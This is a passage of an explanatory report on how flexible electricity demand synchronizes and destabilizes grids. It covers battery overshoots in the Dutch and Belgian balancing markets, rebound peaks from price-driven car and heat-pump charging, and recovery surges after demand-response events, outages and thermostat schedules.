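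With 1,000 MW of flexible consumption and a surplus of 500 MW, the limit would allow consumption to change by 200 MW per minute, so the surplus would be gone after two and a half minutes. If the companies see data that are two minutes old, they keep increasing consumption for another two minutes and cause a shortage of 400 MW, compared with 500 MW without the limit. If the data are five minutes old, all 1,000 MW are on before the companies see that the surplus is gone. The shortage is then 500 MW again, so in this example the limit would not reduce it. The limit would still slow the change, which gives the reserves a better chance to respond.

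The trade associations argued that the limit would not last because it is a percentage, so the permitted change grows with the number of machines. With 5,000 MW of responsive capacity, 20 percent per minute is 1,000 MW per minute. They also saw fast machines as an advantage of the future grid and objected to making batteries behave like gas plants. They preferred more and easier access to the official reserves, faster reserve products and more transparent data. TenneT replied that it was working on all of these, but that companies reacting faster than its reserves would always amplify the swings.

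Netbeheer Nederland had considered three other options. TenneT could stop publishing the balance delta, but then it would have to buy more reserve energy and would lose the benefits of passive balancing. Faster reserves would take a long time to introduce and would not remove the oscillations completely. The association rejected the third option, accepting the swings as normal for a flexible, renewable grid, because in extreme cases they could bring the grid into an emergency state. It also did not expect the ramp limit to be enough by itself. TenneT was planning to activate fewer reserves during strong swings, and it was studying whether to stop publishing the balance delta while they lasted.

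### The withdrawn rule and the calmer grid

The network operators withdrew the proposed limit in January 2026, and the regulator never adopted it. Netbeheer Nederland's *Intrekken codewijzigingsvoorstel operationele maximale regelsnelheid* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to doubts about whether the limit was practical and enforceable. It would have applied only to machines reacting to the balance delta. A company could still have changed its power at any speed to correct an error in its own schedule or to follow a grid operator's instruction. A battery's change in power looks the same in each case, and it was unclear to ACM how the operators would check the reason for it. The trade associations had raised this objection a year earlier. The operators promised a broader proposal later in 2026, with more attention to enforcement.

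Meanwhile, the Dutch figures had improved without the limit. ENTSO-E reports each country's control error, the imbalance that remains after the reserves have acted, as quarter-hour averages. The standard deviation of the Dutch error was 54 MW in November 2024 and 72 MW in January 2025. It stayed at 60 MW or above until May and then fell to 28 MW by December. In January, the error was between 196 MW on one side of zero and 183 MW on the other in 98 percent of quarter-hours. In December, the corresponding bounds were 73 MW and 76 MW.

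The longer delay does not clearly explain the improvement. The error was already rising before December 2024, kept rising for a month afterwards and only fell clearly from June. TenneT had also enlarged its reserves and redesigned the controller for the automatic reserves, and ENTSO-E gives no cause for the improvement. The figures also do not show whether the fast swings have stopped, because a 1 GW swing that reverses every two minutes would barely affect a quarter-hour average.

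### How much passive balancing is too much

The Belgian grid operator, Elia, also encourages passive balancing and publishes a price every minute. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if many more batteries followed this price. They started with the real Belgian imbalance for every minute of 2023. In each simulated minute, the operator covers the imbalance with the cheapest available reserves and calculates the price. The batteries see this price two minutes later. They discharge at full power if it is above an upper threshold, charge at full power if it is below a lower one, and otherwise do nothing. Their response becomes part of the imbalance and so affects later prices.

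Bruninx and colleagues divided the batteries into three groups that accept different levels of financial risk, and gave each group the thresholds that would have worked best for it with the actual prices of 2022. These prices did not include the effect of the simulated batteries, so the thresholds do not account for the batteries' own influence on the market.

The first 200 MW of extra batteries lowered the cost of balancing the grid by about 12.5 percent and made large imbalances less frequent. As more batteries were added, the cost began to rise, and from about 450 MW it was higher than without any extra batteries. The increase came entirely from overshoots, which the operator had to correct with reserves.

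These capacities come on top of the passive balancing that already took place in 2023, because the real imbalance includes its effects. The turning point for the real market could be well above or below 450 MW, because the model simplifies how the market works. The simulated reserves cover every imbalance within the same minute, while real ones need time to respond. The model also leaves out the reserves that Belgium now shares with its neighbours, and the simulated companies do not predict what the others will do.

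The simulation also confirms that quarter-hour averages can hide the problem. As battery capacity grew to 1 GW, the one-minute imbalances became clearly more extreme, while the quarter-hour averages hardly changed. An operator that looked only at the averages would think the grid was stable, even as it used its reserves more and more.

Elia's price formula may contribute to the swings. When the system is within 25 MW of balance, Elia publishes a neutral price so that nobody reacts. Just outside this range, the price can jump, and a small change in the imbalance can switch on many batteries at once, much like the 50-euro threshold on the island. Elia has proposed a formula that makes this transition gradual, but in the simulation the balancing cost was much the same as under the current one. Another proposed formula uses a weighted average of reserve prices instead of the most extreme one.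 It produced the lowest costs from 300 MW of batteries upwards, probably because its milder prices triggered fewer of them. At lower battery capacities, when every reaction was still useful, it did worse than the other formulas.

### A game between two companies

The simulated batteries overshoot because each responds without accounting for the others. Lips and Lens studied two companies that know about each other and still overshoot. In their example, a power plant fails and leaves the grid 200 MW short, and each company can supply up to 150 MW. If only one reacts, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that company earns money. If both react, their 300 MW turns the shortage into a 100 MW surplus, and both lose money.

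| | The other company waits | The other company reacts |
|---|---|---|
| **Reacting earns** | *g* | −*l* |
| **Waiting earns** | 0 | 0 |

The best outcome for the grid is for exactly one company to react. This is also an equilibrium, because neither company would then gain by changing its decision. But there are two such equilibria, and each company prefers the one where it reacts and gets the money. If they can't communicate, they have no way to agree on which to choose.

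There is a third equilibrium, in which both companies decide at random. If the other company reacts with probability *p*, reacting earns $(1-p)g - pl$ on average. This is zero, the same as for waiting, when

$$p = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

Both companies react at the same time with probability $p^2$. Lips and Lens calculated the possible gain, *g*, and the possible loss, *l*, with a model of the grid and its reserves. Under Dutch prices, if the companies decide ten minutes into the quarter-hour and follow the limit of 20 percent per minute, *g* is 0.45 and *l* is 0.19 on a common scale. Each company then reacts about 70 percent of the time, and they overshoot in about half of all rounds. If they decide after one minute and have fast batteries, *l* is larger than *g*, and they overshoot in only about one round in eight.

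Timing matters partly because imbalances are settled per quarter-hour. After ten minutes of shortage, the quarter-hour will usually still count as short, so reacting can pay even if the grid has a surplus by the end. The loss then comes mainly in the next quarter-hour. Lips and Lens therefore consider TenneT's longer delay counterproductive, since it could lead companies to decide later. In most of their results, the ramp limit also makes overshooting slightly more likely, though they see it as good for stability because it slows the swings.

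They also simulated companies that learn from experience. When the companies usually chose the option that had paid better but sometimes tried the other, they overshot in 14 to 26 percent of rounds on average, depending on the prices, the timing and the speed of their batteries. When they always chose the option that looked best, overshoots almost disappeared, because one company learned to react and the other learned to wait.

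Lips and Lens conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, however an operator implements it. Their evidence is limited. The 50 percent figure comes from the random equilibrium in the worst case they tested, and companies that differ will often settle on an equilibrium where only one reacts. But a real market has many more companies, which makes it harder to work out whose turn it is. Lips and Lens suggest giving companies clear information as early as possible in each quarter-hour and a way to communicate so that they can take turns.

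### Why companies keep reacting

In the Belgian simulation, the profit per megawatt of battery fell steeply as the first 200 MW joined and more slowly after that. It was still positive above 450 MW, where the batteries were already making balancing more expensive. (This profit does not include grid fees.)

Companies pay or receive money for their net energy over each quarter-hour. In the on-off example with a response every two minutes, the grid is always 500 MW above or below balance, so reserves that cancelled this fully would have to deliver 125 MWh of corrections in a quarter-hour. The settled imbalance is only about 8 MWh, because most of the surplus and shortage cancel out. Bruninx and colleagues found that the settlement payments did not fully cover the cost of correcting the overshoots, so the operator bore part of it.

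The Dutch two-price rule is meant for this case, because it makes companies lose money in quarter-hours when TenneT has to reverse its reserves. But a company has to decide what to do before it knows whether that will happen.

A company also has little reason to hold back alone. If the owner of a 10 MW battery stops reacting while others with 990 MW continue, the overshoot shrinks by 10 MW and the owner loses all the income. TenneT asked companies several times to limit their ramp rate voluntarily. Some replied that they would not do so until the rules required it, because their competitors might not comply.

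Lower profits push some companies out. VEMW, which represents large energy users, said in the February 2025 meeting that some of its members had begun to react less because it was no longer worth the trouble. In the Belgian simulation, with at least 100 MW of batteries, the most cautious group earned more than the middle group, possibly because its batteries react only to more extreme prices, when an overshoot is less likely. But companies will keep joining as long as they can make a profit, and in the simulation they still could when adding more batteries harmed the grid.

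Bruninx and colleagues suggest that operators could charge machines that contribute to large overshoots or require them to respond in a certain pattern. A charge would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but the operator would have to identify the machines responsible. In the February meeting, TenneT said that it did not then want to introduce an extra charge for quarter-hours with reversed reserves.

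## New demand peaks when devices chase the same cheap hours

Companies in the Dutch and Belgian balancing markets overshoot partly because they react to data that are minutes old. Households that pay hourly day-ahead prices avoid this problem because they know the next day's prices in advance and can plan when to charge their cars. But their neighbours see the same prices and schedule charging for the same hours. If all the cars on a street start charging in the cheapest hour of the night, they can create a *rebound peak*, a new maximum in load at a time when the local grid used to have plenty of spare capacity.

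Researchers disagree about how large such peaks will be. Most simulations of price-driven car charging have found that the local peak at least doubles. In 2026 Lion Hirth, an energy economist in Berlin who also runs a consultancy, argued that these simulations greatly overstate the problem because they treat prices as fixed.

### The transformer at the end of the street

A small transformer links each neighbourhood to the rest of the grid. A typical German one serves about 100 households. In North America, one often serves fewer than a dozen (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024, *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*). These transformers can briefly carry up to twice their rated load, but frequent overloads wear them out early.

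Grid companies rely on load diversity when they size transformers. In the German neighbourhood that Hirth simulated, the average household draws 7.2 kW in its busiest hour of the year. The 100 households would need 720 kW if those hours coincided, but their highest joint load is only 169 kW, on a February evening.

An electric car charging at 11 kW draws more than a typical home does at its peak, and 50 such cars can draw 550 kW. They would rarely all charge at once if they started at random times, because a car can recharge a typical day's driving in less than an hour. A common price removes this variation in start times. If electricity costs 5.0 cents at 2 a.m. and 5.1 cents at 3 a.m., charging entirely in the 2 a.m. hour is slightly cheaper for every car. Heat pumps that can store heat are also cheapest to run in that hour.

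A simple night tariff leads electric cars to start charging together when the cheap rate begins. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) used charging sessions from a pilot project to calculate what would have happened if the cars had waited for a cheap rate at midnight. The peaks were sharper than those of unmanaged charging, and on several days of one week they were also much higher.

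### Sixty devices behind one transformer

*Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks* (Hein, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rural German feeder, the part of the grid behind one local transformer. The feeder has 97 nodes, 99 customers and a 250-kilovolt-ampere transformer (roughly 250 kW). The 913 runs compared seven strategies across different seasons, prices and shares of customers with electric cars, heat pumps and solar panels.

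The table gives the results for a winter week in which 30 percent of customers have a car, 30 percent a heat pump and 30 percent solar panels.

| Strategy | Highest load (percent of rating) | Hours above rating in the week |
|---|---|---|
| No cars or heat pumps | 38 | 0 |
| All cars start at 6 p.m. or when they get home | 138 | 4.25 |
| Each car has its own random start time around 6 p.m. | 79 | 0 |
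| Each device minimizes its own cost | 253 | 7 |
| The same, with a time-variable grid fee | 253 | 7 |
| Central plan for the lowest cost | 102 | 12.75 |
| Central plan for the lowest peak | 38 | 0 |

The cars drive the same trips and charge the same amount of energy in every strategy that includes them. When each device minimizes its own cost, it runs at full power in the cheapest quarter-hours of the night. At full power, 30 cars and 30 heat pumps draw 570 kW, more than twice the transformer's rating. Even several hours of cheap electricity don't spread out the demand, because some quarter-hours are always slightly cheaper than the rest.

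Equipping another 30 percent of customers with heat pumps adds about 10 percentage points to the transformer's peak if the pumps follow the need for heat, but about 110 points if they follow the price, although the houses need the same amount of heat. With cars alone, the peak reached 478 percent of the transformer's rating when 90 percent of customers had a car.

Hein and colleagues got similar results when they tried 52 winter price weeks from 2022 to 2025. Every peak was between 249 and 263 percent, and giving the heat pumps different sizes and efficiencies lowered the peak by only 1 to 3 percent. The problem was smaller in summer, and in 16 of 52 price weeks the cars that all started charging at 6 p.m. caused a higher peak than the cost-minimizing devices.

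Some of the assumptions favour synchronization. The heat pumps are powerful enough to refill their heat stores in about 20 minutes, all the cars have the same battery and charger, and every device has a week of prices in advance. The 253 percent figure is therefore a stress test of one feeder, not a forecast for a typical village.

Hein and colleagues also tested a remedy that German grid companies already offer, a grid fee that varies by time of day. In the town of Norderstedt, the fee is high from 6 to 10 p.m. and low from midnight to 6 a.m., but only from October to March. The fee mostly moved the peak to a different time. In the 104 price weeks with this fee, the peak fell in the low-fee hours 99 times, compared with 53 times without it. The fee never lowered the peak by much more than a tenth. It lowered the peak by more than one percentage point in 44 weeks and raised it by more than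 one point in 9.

### What changes when prices respond

The devices in this simulation face fixed prices. That is reasonable for one village, but a whole country of such devices would move the market price.

Most researchers have left out the effect of the devices' demand on prices. Hirth reviewed 38 simulations of price-driven car charging and found that 34 of them hold prices fixed. So do all 18 simulations in his review of home batteries.

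His own simulation of electric cars starts with a neighbourhood of 100 households and copies it 190,000 times to represent Germany's one- and two-family houses. Half of the households own an electric car, for a total of 9.5 million cars. Each car minimizes its household's electricity bill and can sell electricity back to the grid. One version of the simulation uses the actual hourly prices of 2025. In the other, the price rises with the load on the country's power plants, including the cars' charging, and the model searches for prices and charging plans that are consistent with each other.

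The neighbourhood's peak load, measured as the average over the busiest 1 percent of hours, rises by 324 percent with fixed prices and by 24 percent with responsive prices. These figures matter for a transformer, which has to carry the whole load. But the cars also add 18 percent to the neighbourhood's yearly consumption. If a peak that grows by the same 18 percent is counted as unchanged, the increases are 260 percent with fixed prices and 5 percent with responsive prices.

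Responsive prices lower the peak in two ways. Each car spreads its charging over more hours at lower power, like the home batteries in the first section. The gap between cheap and expensive hours also shrinks, which makes it less profitable to buy electricity at night and sell it later. The cars send more than two thirds of the electricity they charge back to the house or the grid under fixed prices, but about half under responsive prices. Their charging depends more on when their owners drive and how much solar power they have, which differ from house to house.

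Much of the peak under fixed prices comes from cars trading electricity. If the cars can only charge, the adjusted increase in the peak is 119 percent with fixed prices, while responsive prices lower the peak by 6 percent. This still supports Hirth's argument, but 260 percent is a poor estimate for cars that cannot sell electricity.

In all four earlier simulations with responsive prices, the price feedback makes peaks smaller, but it does not always come close to removing them. In Hirth's summary of a German study by Lilienkamp and colleagues, the national charging peak was 75 percent higher with fixed prices than with responsive ones. Even with responsive prices, the cars added as much as 40 GW of demand in single hours. In a Dutch study with a lot of wind power, cost-minimizing cars raised the peak on a local cable by 47 percent, compared with 35 percent for cars that charged regardless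 of price.

### Two formulas for home batteries

For home batteries, Hirth found an increase of 83 percent with fixed prices and a decrease of 6 percent with responsive ones. Hirth explains the difference with two short formulas. With fixed prices, the new peak is

$$C^* = B_c + Xp$$

With responsive prices, it is

$$C^* = B_v + s\sqrt{rE}$$

The values below are from the German base case, in which half of the households have a battery. Net demand is national electricity demand minus wind and solar power.

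| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $C^*$ | Highest load on the transformer while the batteries charge | The result |
| $B_c$ | Neighbourhood's load without batteries in the cheapest hour | 78 kW |
| $X$ | Number of batteries in the neighbourhood | 50 |
| $p$ | Charging power of one battery | 4 kW |
| $B_v$ | Neighbourhood's load without batteries when national net demand is lowest | 68 kW |
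| $s$ | Neighbourhood's share of the country's home battery storage | 1/190,000, or about 0.0000053 |
| $r$ | Rate at which national net demand falls before its lowest point and rises after it | 3.9 GW per hour |
| $E$ | Energy that all home batteries in the country charge in that night | 76 GWh |

The fixed-price formula adds the full power of all the batteries to the load that is already there:

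$$78 + 50 \times 4 = 278 \text{ kW}$$

This is 64 percent above the old peak of 169 kW. (The figure of 83 percent refers to the busiest 1 percent of hours instead of the single highest one.)

The responsive formula describes how the batteries fill the overnight dip in national net demand, which is roughly V-shaped on a graph. The batteries start charging at the bottom of the dip, where electricity is cheapest, and add load until net demand, and with it the price, is level across all the hours when they charge.

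Suppose this raises the lowest point by *D* gigawatts. The filled part of the V is a triangle with a height of *D* and a width of 2*D*/*r* hours. Its area is the energy that the batteries charge:

$$\frac{D^2}{r} = E \quad\text{and therefore}\quad D = \sqrt{rE}$$

With the German values, *D* is √(3.9 × 76), or about 17.2 GW. Each of the 190,000 neighbourhoods takes an equal share, about 91 kW. Adding the 68 kW of other load gives 159 kW, which is below the old peak. The full simulation gives 163 kW for the same night.

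The formula for the responsive peak does not include the batteries' charging power. If every battery could charge at 8 kW instead of 4 kW, the fixed-price peak would rise from 278 to 478 kW, but the responsive peak would stay at 159 kW. In Hirth's simulation, doubling or halving the power also left the highest charging load on winter nights unchanged. More storage raises the peak, but less than proportionally. Doubling the number of batteries nationwide would increase their combined charging load by only 41 percent, because the larger fleet would also charge over more hours.

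The formula's result depends on what counts as *E*. The simulation also includes 60 GWh of large-scale storage, but the home batteries will charge at slightly higher night-time prices than this storage will, so they displace it. If *E* included the large-scale storage, the formula would give 136 kW, well below the simulated 163 kW. The model also cannot predict which night will have the highest peak, so Hirth takes the night from the simulation.

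### Clusters, fixed fees and unprepared retailers

The responsive formula assumes that batteries are spread evenly across the country. If only half the neighbourhoods have them, *E* falls to 38 GWh and *s* doubles. The batteries then raise the lowest point of net demand by 12.2 GW, but only 95,000 neighbourhoods share this load. Each takes 128 kW, and its peak rises to 196 kW, 16 percent above the old one.

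Hirth ran similar tests for electric cars. The table shows how much the peak rises after the adjustment for higher consumption.

| Test | Fixed prices | Responsive prices |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars in only half of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +42% |
| Cars in only a quarter of the neighbourhoods | +260% | +78% |
| Single highest hour of the year | +215% | +18% |
| Scenario for 2035, with more wind and solar power | +264% | +43% |
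| Measured household load from Zurich | +344% | +41% |

Responsive prices remove most of the increase in every test, but the base case is one of the more favourable tests. When only a quarter of the neighbourhoods have cars, the unadjusted peak roughly doubles. Hirth accepts that grid companies should watch such clusters.

Local clusters of electric cars are also likely to form before the cars are common nationally, because early buyers tend to live near one another, as Bailey and colleagues note. While the national fleet is small, its charging has little effect on hourly prices, even if one street has many cars on hourly tariffs. Hirth's base case, which shows a small increase, describes a later stage, when electric cars are common almost everywhere.

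A neighbourhood can also hit a new peak when its weather differs from the rest of the country's. On a sunny day, low national prices make home batteries charge at midday, normally from local solar panels. If one neighbourhood is under cloud, its batteries draw from the grid instead. Hirth estimates that they would draw about 145 kW, when the neighbourhood's demand is only about 110 kW below its old peak.

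Fixed parts of the electricity bill can synchronize charging again even when the wholesale price responds to demand. Once batteries have levelled the price across the night, a grid fee that is one cent lower after midnight is enough to make them all charge then. In a simulation Hirth reports, a tariff with preset prices for different times of day produced the same peak as fixed wholesale prices, even though the preset prices came from the model with responsive prices. This supports Hein and colleagues' finding about the Norderstedt fee. A local fee also applies to too few customers for their charging to move the wholesale price enough to offset it.

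Hirth's assumption that retailers correctly predict their customers' response is harder to test. If retailers don't account for the cars, the day-ahead price in the cheapest hour stays low and all the cars charge then. The retailers' last-minute purchases drive up the short-term price, but customers don't face it because they pay the day-ahead price. The local transformer has to carry the same peak as with fixed prices.

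Retailers and traders have financial reasons to learn from such mistakes, but identical batteries can still switch their charging together from one hour to another. Hirth's simulations avoid this by calculating the end point directly and assuming that households follow the matching charging plan. But chargers that all use the same software and choose the earliest of several equally cheap hours will still start together.

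Bailey and colleagues tested only fixed cheap hours, but they expect hourly prices to make local peaks worse than simple night tariffs do, because the cheapest period would be even shorter. That is plausible while the price stays fixed, but it leaves out the feedback that Hirth describes.

### What field trials have found

For that experiment, Bailey and colleagues recruited the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. From July 2023, one group received 3.5 Canadian cents for every kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The reward reduced the price by about 19 percent. A control group received no reward, and a company scheduled the charging of a third group.

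Few participants lived close together, so the researchers assigned them to imaginary transformers with ten cars each, added typical household consumption, and compared the total with realistic transformer limits. The reward reduced overloads in the expensive hours by about 70 percent but increased them in the cheap hours by 133 percent. Compared with the control group, the average maximum demand of ten cars was 24 percent higher with the reward and 17 percent lower with scheduled charging.

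Simulations based on a British trial showed a stronger effect. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected data from 96 homes where a company timed car charging for cheap night tariffs, typically from 11.30 p.m. to 5.30 a.m. They then added these charging patterns to simulated networks of 120 and 205 households. When about 20 percent of households had an electric car, a new peak appeared around 1 a.m. It was higher than the evening peak once the share passed 30 percent, and 2.4 to 4 times as high at the largest shares, depending on the network.

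Home batteries have produced a similar peak. Hirth's review includes a randomized British experiment by Lopez Garcia and colleagues with 708 solar and battery installations in low-income households. The households' tariff was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. After installation, they drew the most electricity at 2 a.m., about 40 percent more than at their previous evening peak.

In all these trials, the cheap hours were set in advance. The trials confirm that people and their chargers respond strongly to such tariffs, and the fixed-price formula predicts new peaks in exactly these cases. But they cannot show whether a responsive wholesale price would have spread the charging out.

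A trial in Utrecht, the Netherlands, comes closer, and it found no new peak. In *Dynamic Grid Tariffs for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Brinkel, Markotić and colleagues report 2022 results for 28 public charging stations in five local grids. Software scheduled most of the charging to minimize the combined cost of day-ahead electricity and a grid fee. The fee was zero until the load on the transformer reached 60 percent of its limit, 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from there to 80 percent, and 4 cents above that. The rising fee prevented the cars from all using the cheapest rate at once. The load exceeded the limit 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent under uncontrolled charging.

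The fee may not have been the main reason. When Brinkel and colleagues simulated the same charging sessions, the load exceeded the limit 0.9 percent of the time with the fee and 1.0 percent with day-ahead prices alone. Electricity was usually cheap when the local load was low, so the price already moved charging away from the busiest hours. Each grid had only about 11 charging points. The real transformers had plenty of capacity, so the researchers had to invent a lower limit that changed with the forecast. They report how often the load exceeded this limit but not how high the new peaks were. The trial is therefore weak evidence about streets where half of the households have an electric car.

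Only one other field study in Hirth's review of car charging used hourly market prices. It analysed meter data from Denmark, including a transformer in a residential area with many electric cars. Of the overloads, 76 percent occurred in the cheap hours of the night, and the load was up to 50 percent above the transformer's rating. But Danish customers also pay a grid fee that is lower at night, so the data cannot separate the effect of the market price from that of the fixed fee.

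### What would settle the dispute

A decisive test would measure the load on real transformers in neighbourhoods where many households pay hourly wholesale prices and a grid fee that is the same at all hours. Researchers would assign some neighbourhoods to this tariff at random and leave others on a flat one. The country would also need enough price-driven cars or batteries to affect the wholesale price. A trial with a few hundred households in a country with few such devices would probably find a rebound peak even if Hirth is right, because their demand would be too small to change the price.

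Such a test could also compare neighbourhoods with slower and faster chargers. In Hirth's simulation, doubling the cars' charging power from 11 to 22 kW changes the increase in peak demand from 260 to 549 percent with fixed prices, but only from 5 to 8 percent with responsive prices. A difference this large should be visible in transformer data even if the simulation's exact numbers are wrong.

Researchers could answer part of the question sooner using retailers' records. For each hour, they could compare the electricity a retailer bought the day before with the amount its customers on hourly tariffs used. If retailers anticipate the response, the differences should average close to zero. If retailers repeatedly buy too little for the cheapest hours, and traders don't make up the difference in the day-ahead market, the price cannot spread the charging in the way Hirth's simulation assumes.

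## Surges after a demand-response event ends

Devices can also create a joint peak without shifting their use to cheap hours. On hot afternoons, many utilities reduce demand on the grid with a *demand-response event*, in which they switch off air conditioners in enrolled homes for a few hours or raise their thermostat settings. When the event ends, these homes are warmer than usual, so their air conditioners start together. This surge is a *recovery peak*, which utilities call snapback.

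### How a switch-off brings rooms into step

A thermostat starts the air conditioner when the room reaches the top of a temperature band and stops it when the room reaches the bottom. Suppose 1,000 units of 3 kW each keep their rooms between 22 and 23 °C. A room warms by 1 °C per hour while its unit is off and cools by 1.5 °C per hour while it is on. Each unit runs for 40 minutes and is off for 60, so it runs 40 percent of the time. As long as the units are at different points in their cycles, about 400 are on at any moment and together draw 1.2 MW.

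Now the utility switches all the units off for an hour. Every room warms by 1 °C, to between 23 and 24 °C, which is above the band. When the utility releases the units, all 1,000 start and draw 3 MW. The coolest rooms need 40 minutes to reach 22 °C, and the warmest need 80.

| Minutes after release | Joint demand (MW) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 3.0 |
| 60 | 1.5 |
| 80 to 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 1.5 |
| 140 | 3.0 |
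| 180 to 200 | 0 |

The event saves 1.2 MWh, but the units use about 1.55 MWh more than usual in the following hour. If the units are all identical, their total load then keeps swinging between zero and 3 MW every 100 minutes, even though the utility sends no further signal.

Many programmes raise the set-point instead of switching units off. If the temperature band rises to 23–24 °C, the units stay off at first and then run again to hold the higher temperature. But when the band moves back down, every room is warmer than the band, so all the units still start at once.

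### How load diversity returns

Real air conditioners differ in power, and houses differ in insulation, so the cycles gradually fall out of step. If the cycles in the example lasted between 90 and 110 minutes, the fastest units would gain a full cycle on the slowest in a little over eight hours. By then the starts would be spread over the whole cycle. With cycles of 80 to 120 minutes, this would take four hours. In a simulation of mixed devices in *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (2012), total demand also oscillated after a sudden change in the devices' common set-point, and the swings gradually died out.

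Random disturbances, such as people opening doors, also break up the common rhythm. Some theorists have proposed adding randomness on purpose. In *Ensemble of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (2017), devices switch on and off at random, at an average rate *r*. When *r* is small, the devices that are on mix with those that are off in a time proportional to 1/*r*.

More frequent switching helps only up to a point, because a device that reacts promptly at the edge of its band behaves like an ordinary thermostat. *Power of Ensemble Diversity and Randomization for Energy Aggregation* (2018) found a critical switching rate at which a population recovers fastest. Demand oscillates on its way back to normal when the rate is higher, and returns smoothly but more slowly when it is lower.

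The utility cannot count on the devices for another event until they have mixed. In the example, a second switch-off 90 minutes after the release would save nothing at first because every unit would already be off. *Mean Field Control for Efficient Mixing of Energy Loads* (2018) therefore recommends a grace period after each event.

### Recovery peaks in homes

Ontario's Peak Perks programme, which controlled about 139,000 participants' thermostats in 2024, provides a good recent measurement. Huston, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report*, used hourly meter data from a group of participants who had agreed to share them. They randomly split this group in half. One half took part in the June and August events and the other in the July and September events, so each served as the other's control group.

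During the nine three-hour events, household demand fell by an average of 0.59 kW per thermostat. In the first hour afterwards it was 0.17 kW above normal, and in the second and third hours it was closer to normal. Across the whole programme, demand fell by about 82 MW during events and then rose to about 24 MW above normal.

This recovery peak is much smaller than the one in the example, where the increase was larger than the cut. This is probably partly because many of Ontario's air conditioners had started running again before the event ended, to hold the higher temperature. Between 18 and 26 percent of the households in the study also overrode the events, so their homes needed less cooling afterward. Hourly data would also average out a surge that lasted only a few minutes.

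Demand surged more before the events than after them. The programme precooled homes so that they would stay comfortable for longer, which added 0.55 kW per thermostat in the hour before an event, more than three times the recovery peak. Precooling is also a shared command that starts many air conditioners at about the same time.

Similar control of heating has a longer history. Some utilities use *ripple control*, in which a coded signal sent through the power lines switches whole groups of devices. In the Swiss homes covered by *Dataset on residential electricity load profiles in Switzerland* (2026), the utility can use it to block heat pumps for up to four hours a day.

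*Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (2026) reports on a pilot that replaced ripple control with a system that spread the running times of heat pumps and water heaters more evenly. On winter days, the new system lowered peaks by an average of 2 to 5 kW compared with ripple control, but it did no better than leaving the devices alone. This suggests that ripple control had been raising the winter peaks.

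### After a power cut

A power cut has the same effect as a demand-response event that nobody can override. Engineers call the surge that follows *cold load pickup*. According to *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), motors and transformers first draw a burst of current for a few seconds. Thermostat-controlled devices then keep demand high for minutes to hours, starting at several times the normal level.

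Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, analysed 30,046 local outages in Indianapolis and measured each surge as a ratio. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.64 in areas with a 25 percent share of heat pumps and 2.91 in areas with a 45 percent share. After adjusting for weather, outage length and other factors, they estimate that a 10-percentage-point increase in the heat-pump share raises the average ratio by 0.17. Few of the outages occurred in areas with many heat pumps, so the figures for the largest surges are less certain.

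In a model that Shi and colleagues trained on these data, heat pumps cause almost no surge above 15 °C. Below 5 °C they cause a large one, partly because many also switch on electric resistance heaters to catch up. Longer outages cause larger surges in cool weather, but in very cold weather the surge stops growing once the outage reaches about two hours, probably because nearly all the heaters are needed by then.

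Plans for restoring power do not always account for this difference. *Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) allows for overloads when several blocks of houses warm up together. But for simplicity, it gives every house the same extra heating demand for the same number of hours, regardless of how long the power was off. The results from Indianapolis suggest this is a fair approximation in severe cold but less so in milder weather.

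### Thermostats that bid for electricity

Thermostats can also synchronize when each one decides for itself whether to run. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid for electricity every five minutes. The warmer a room is relative to its set-point, the more its thermostat bids. A coordinator collects the bids and raises the price when necessary to keep total demand below 70 percent of the maximum.

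For the first six hours, the price was 42 dollars per megawatt-hour. Most bids were lower, so most units stayed off, and within a few hours their rooms had drifted to similar temperatures. The price then fell to 20 dollars, and so many units bid enough to run that demand stayed at the limit for several hours. After another six hours, the price fell to 9 dollars, and demand began to swing widely, repeatedly hitting the limit.

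Giving each household a different set-point did not prevent the swings. A bid depends on how far the room is from its set-point, and these distances had become similar even though the set-points differed. Total demand also fluctuated, though irregularly, when several groups of units had similar bids and each group moved together.

Unlike the operator in the MIT model, this coordinator has every bid before it sets the price. But each bid covers only the next five minutes and doesn't show how much more the thermostat will bid later if heating or cooling is delayed, so the coordinator cannot plan for the backlog it creates.

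These oscillations occurred in a simulation with sudden price changes. Nazir and Hiskens note that demonstration projects with real homes had reduced peak demand this way, but that earlier studies had not examined whether such a market could cause oscillations.

### When the default schedule is the signal

A clock can synchronize homes without any signal from a utility or a market. Many smart thermostats let a house cool down at night and start heating again shortly before the occupants get up. Max Zhang of Cornell University explains in IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids* that if owners keep a factory setting of 6 a.m., their heating all starts at that time. As with a fixed price, there is no feedback to spread out the start times.

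Zhang and his colleague Zachary Lee studied data donated by owners of Ecobee thermostats. Their 2022 paper, *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating*, found that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40 percent higher than earlier estimates, according to Utility Dive. They attribute the difference to homes warming up after automatic night settings, which the earlier estimates had left out.

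The figure is for heat demand, which becomes an electricity peak only where homes heat with electricity. Zhang said at the time that heat pumps were still too rare for this to be a problem. Also, because the comparison is with other estimates, it does not isolate the effect of the default settings the way a trial with randomly assigned schedules would.

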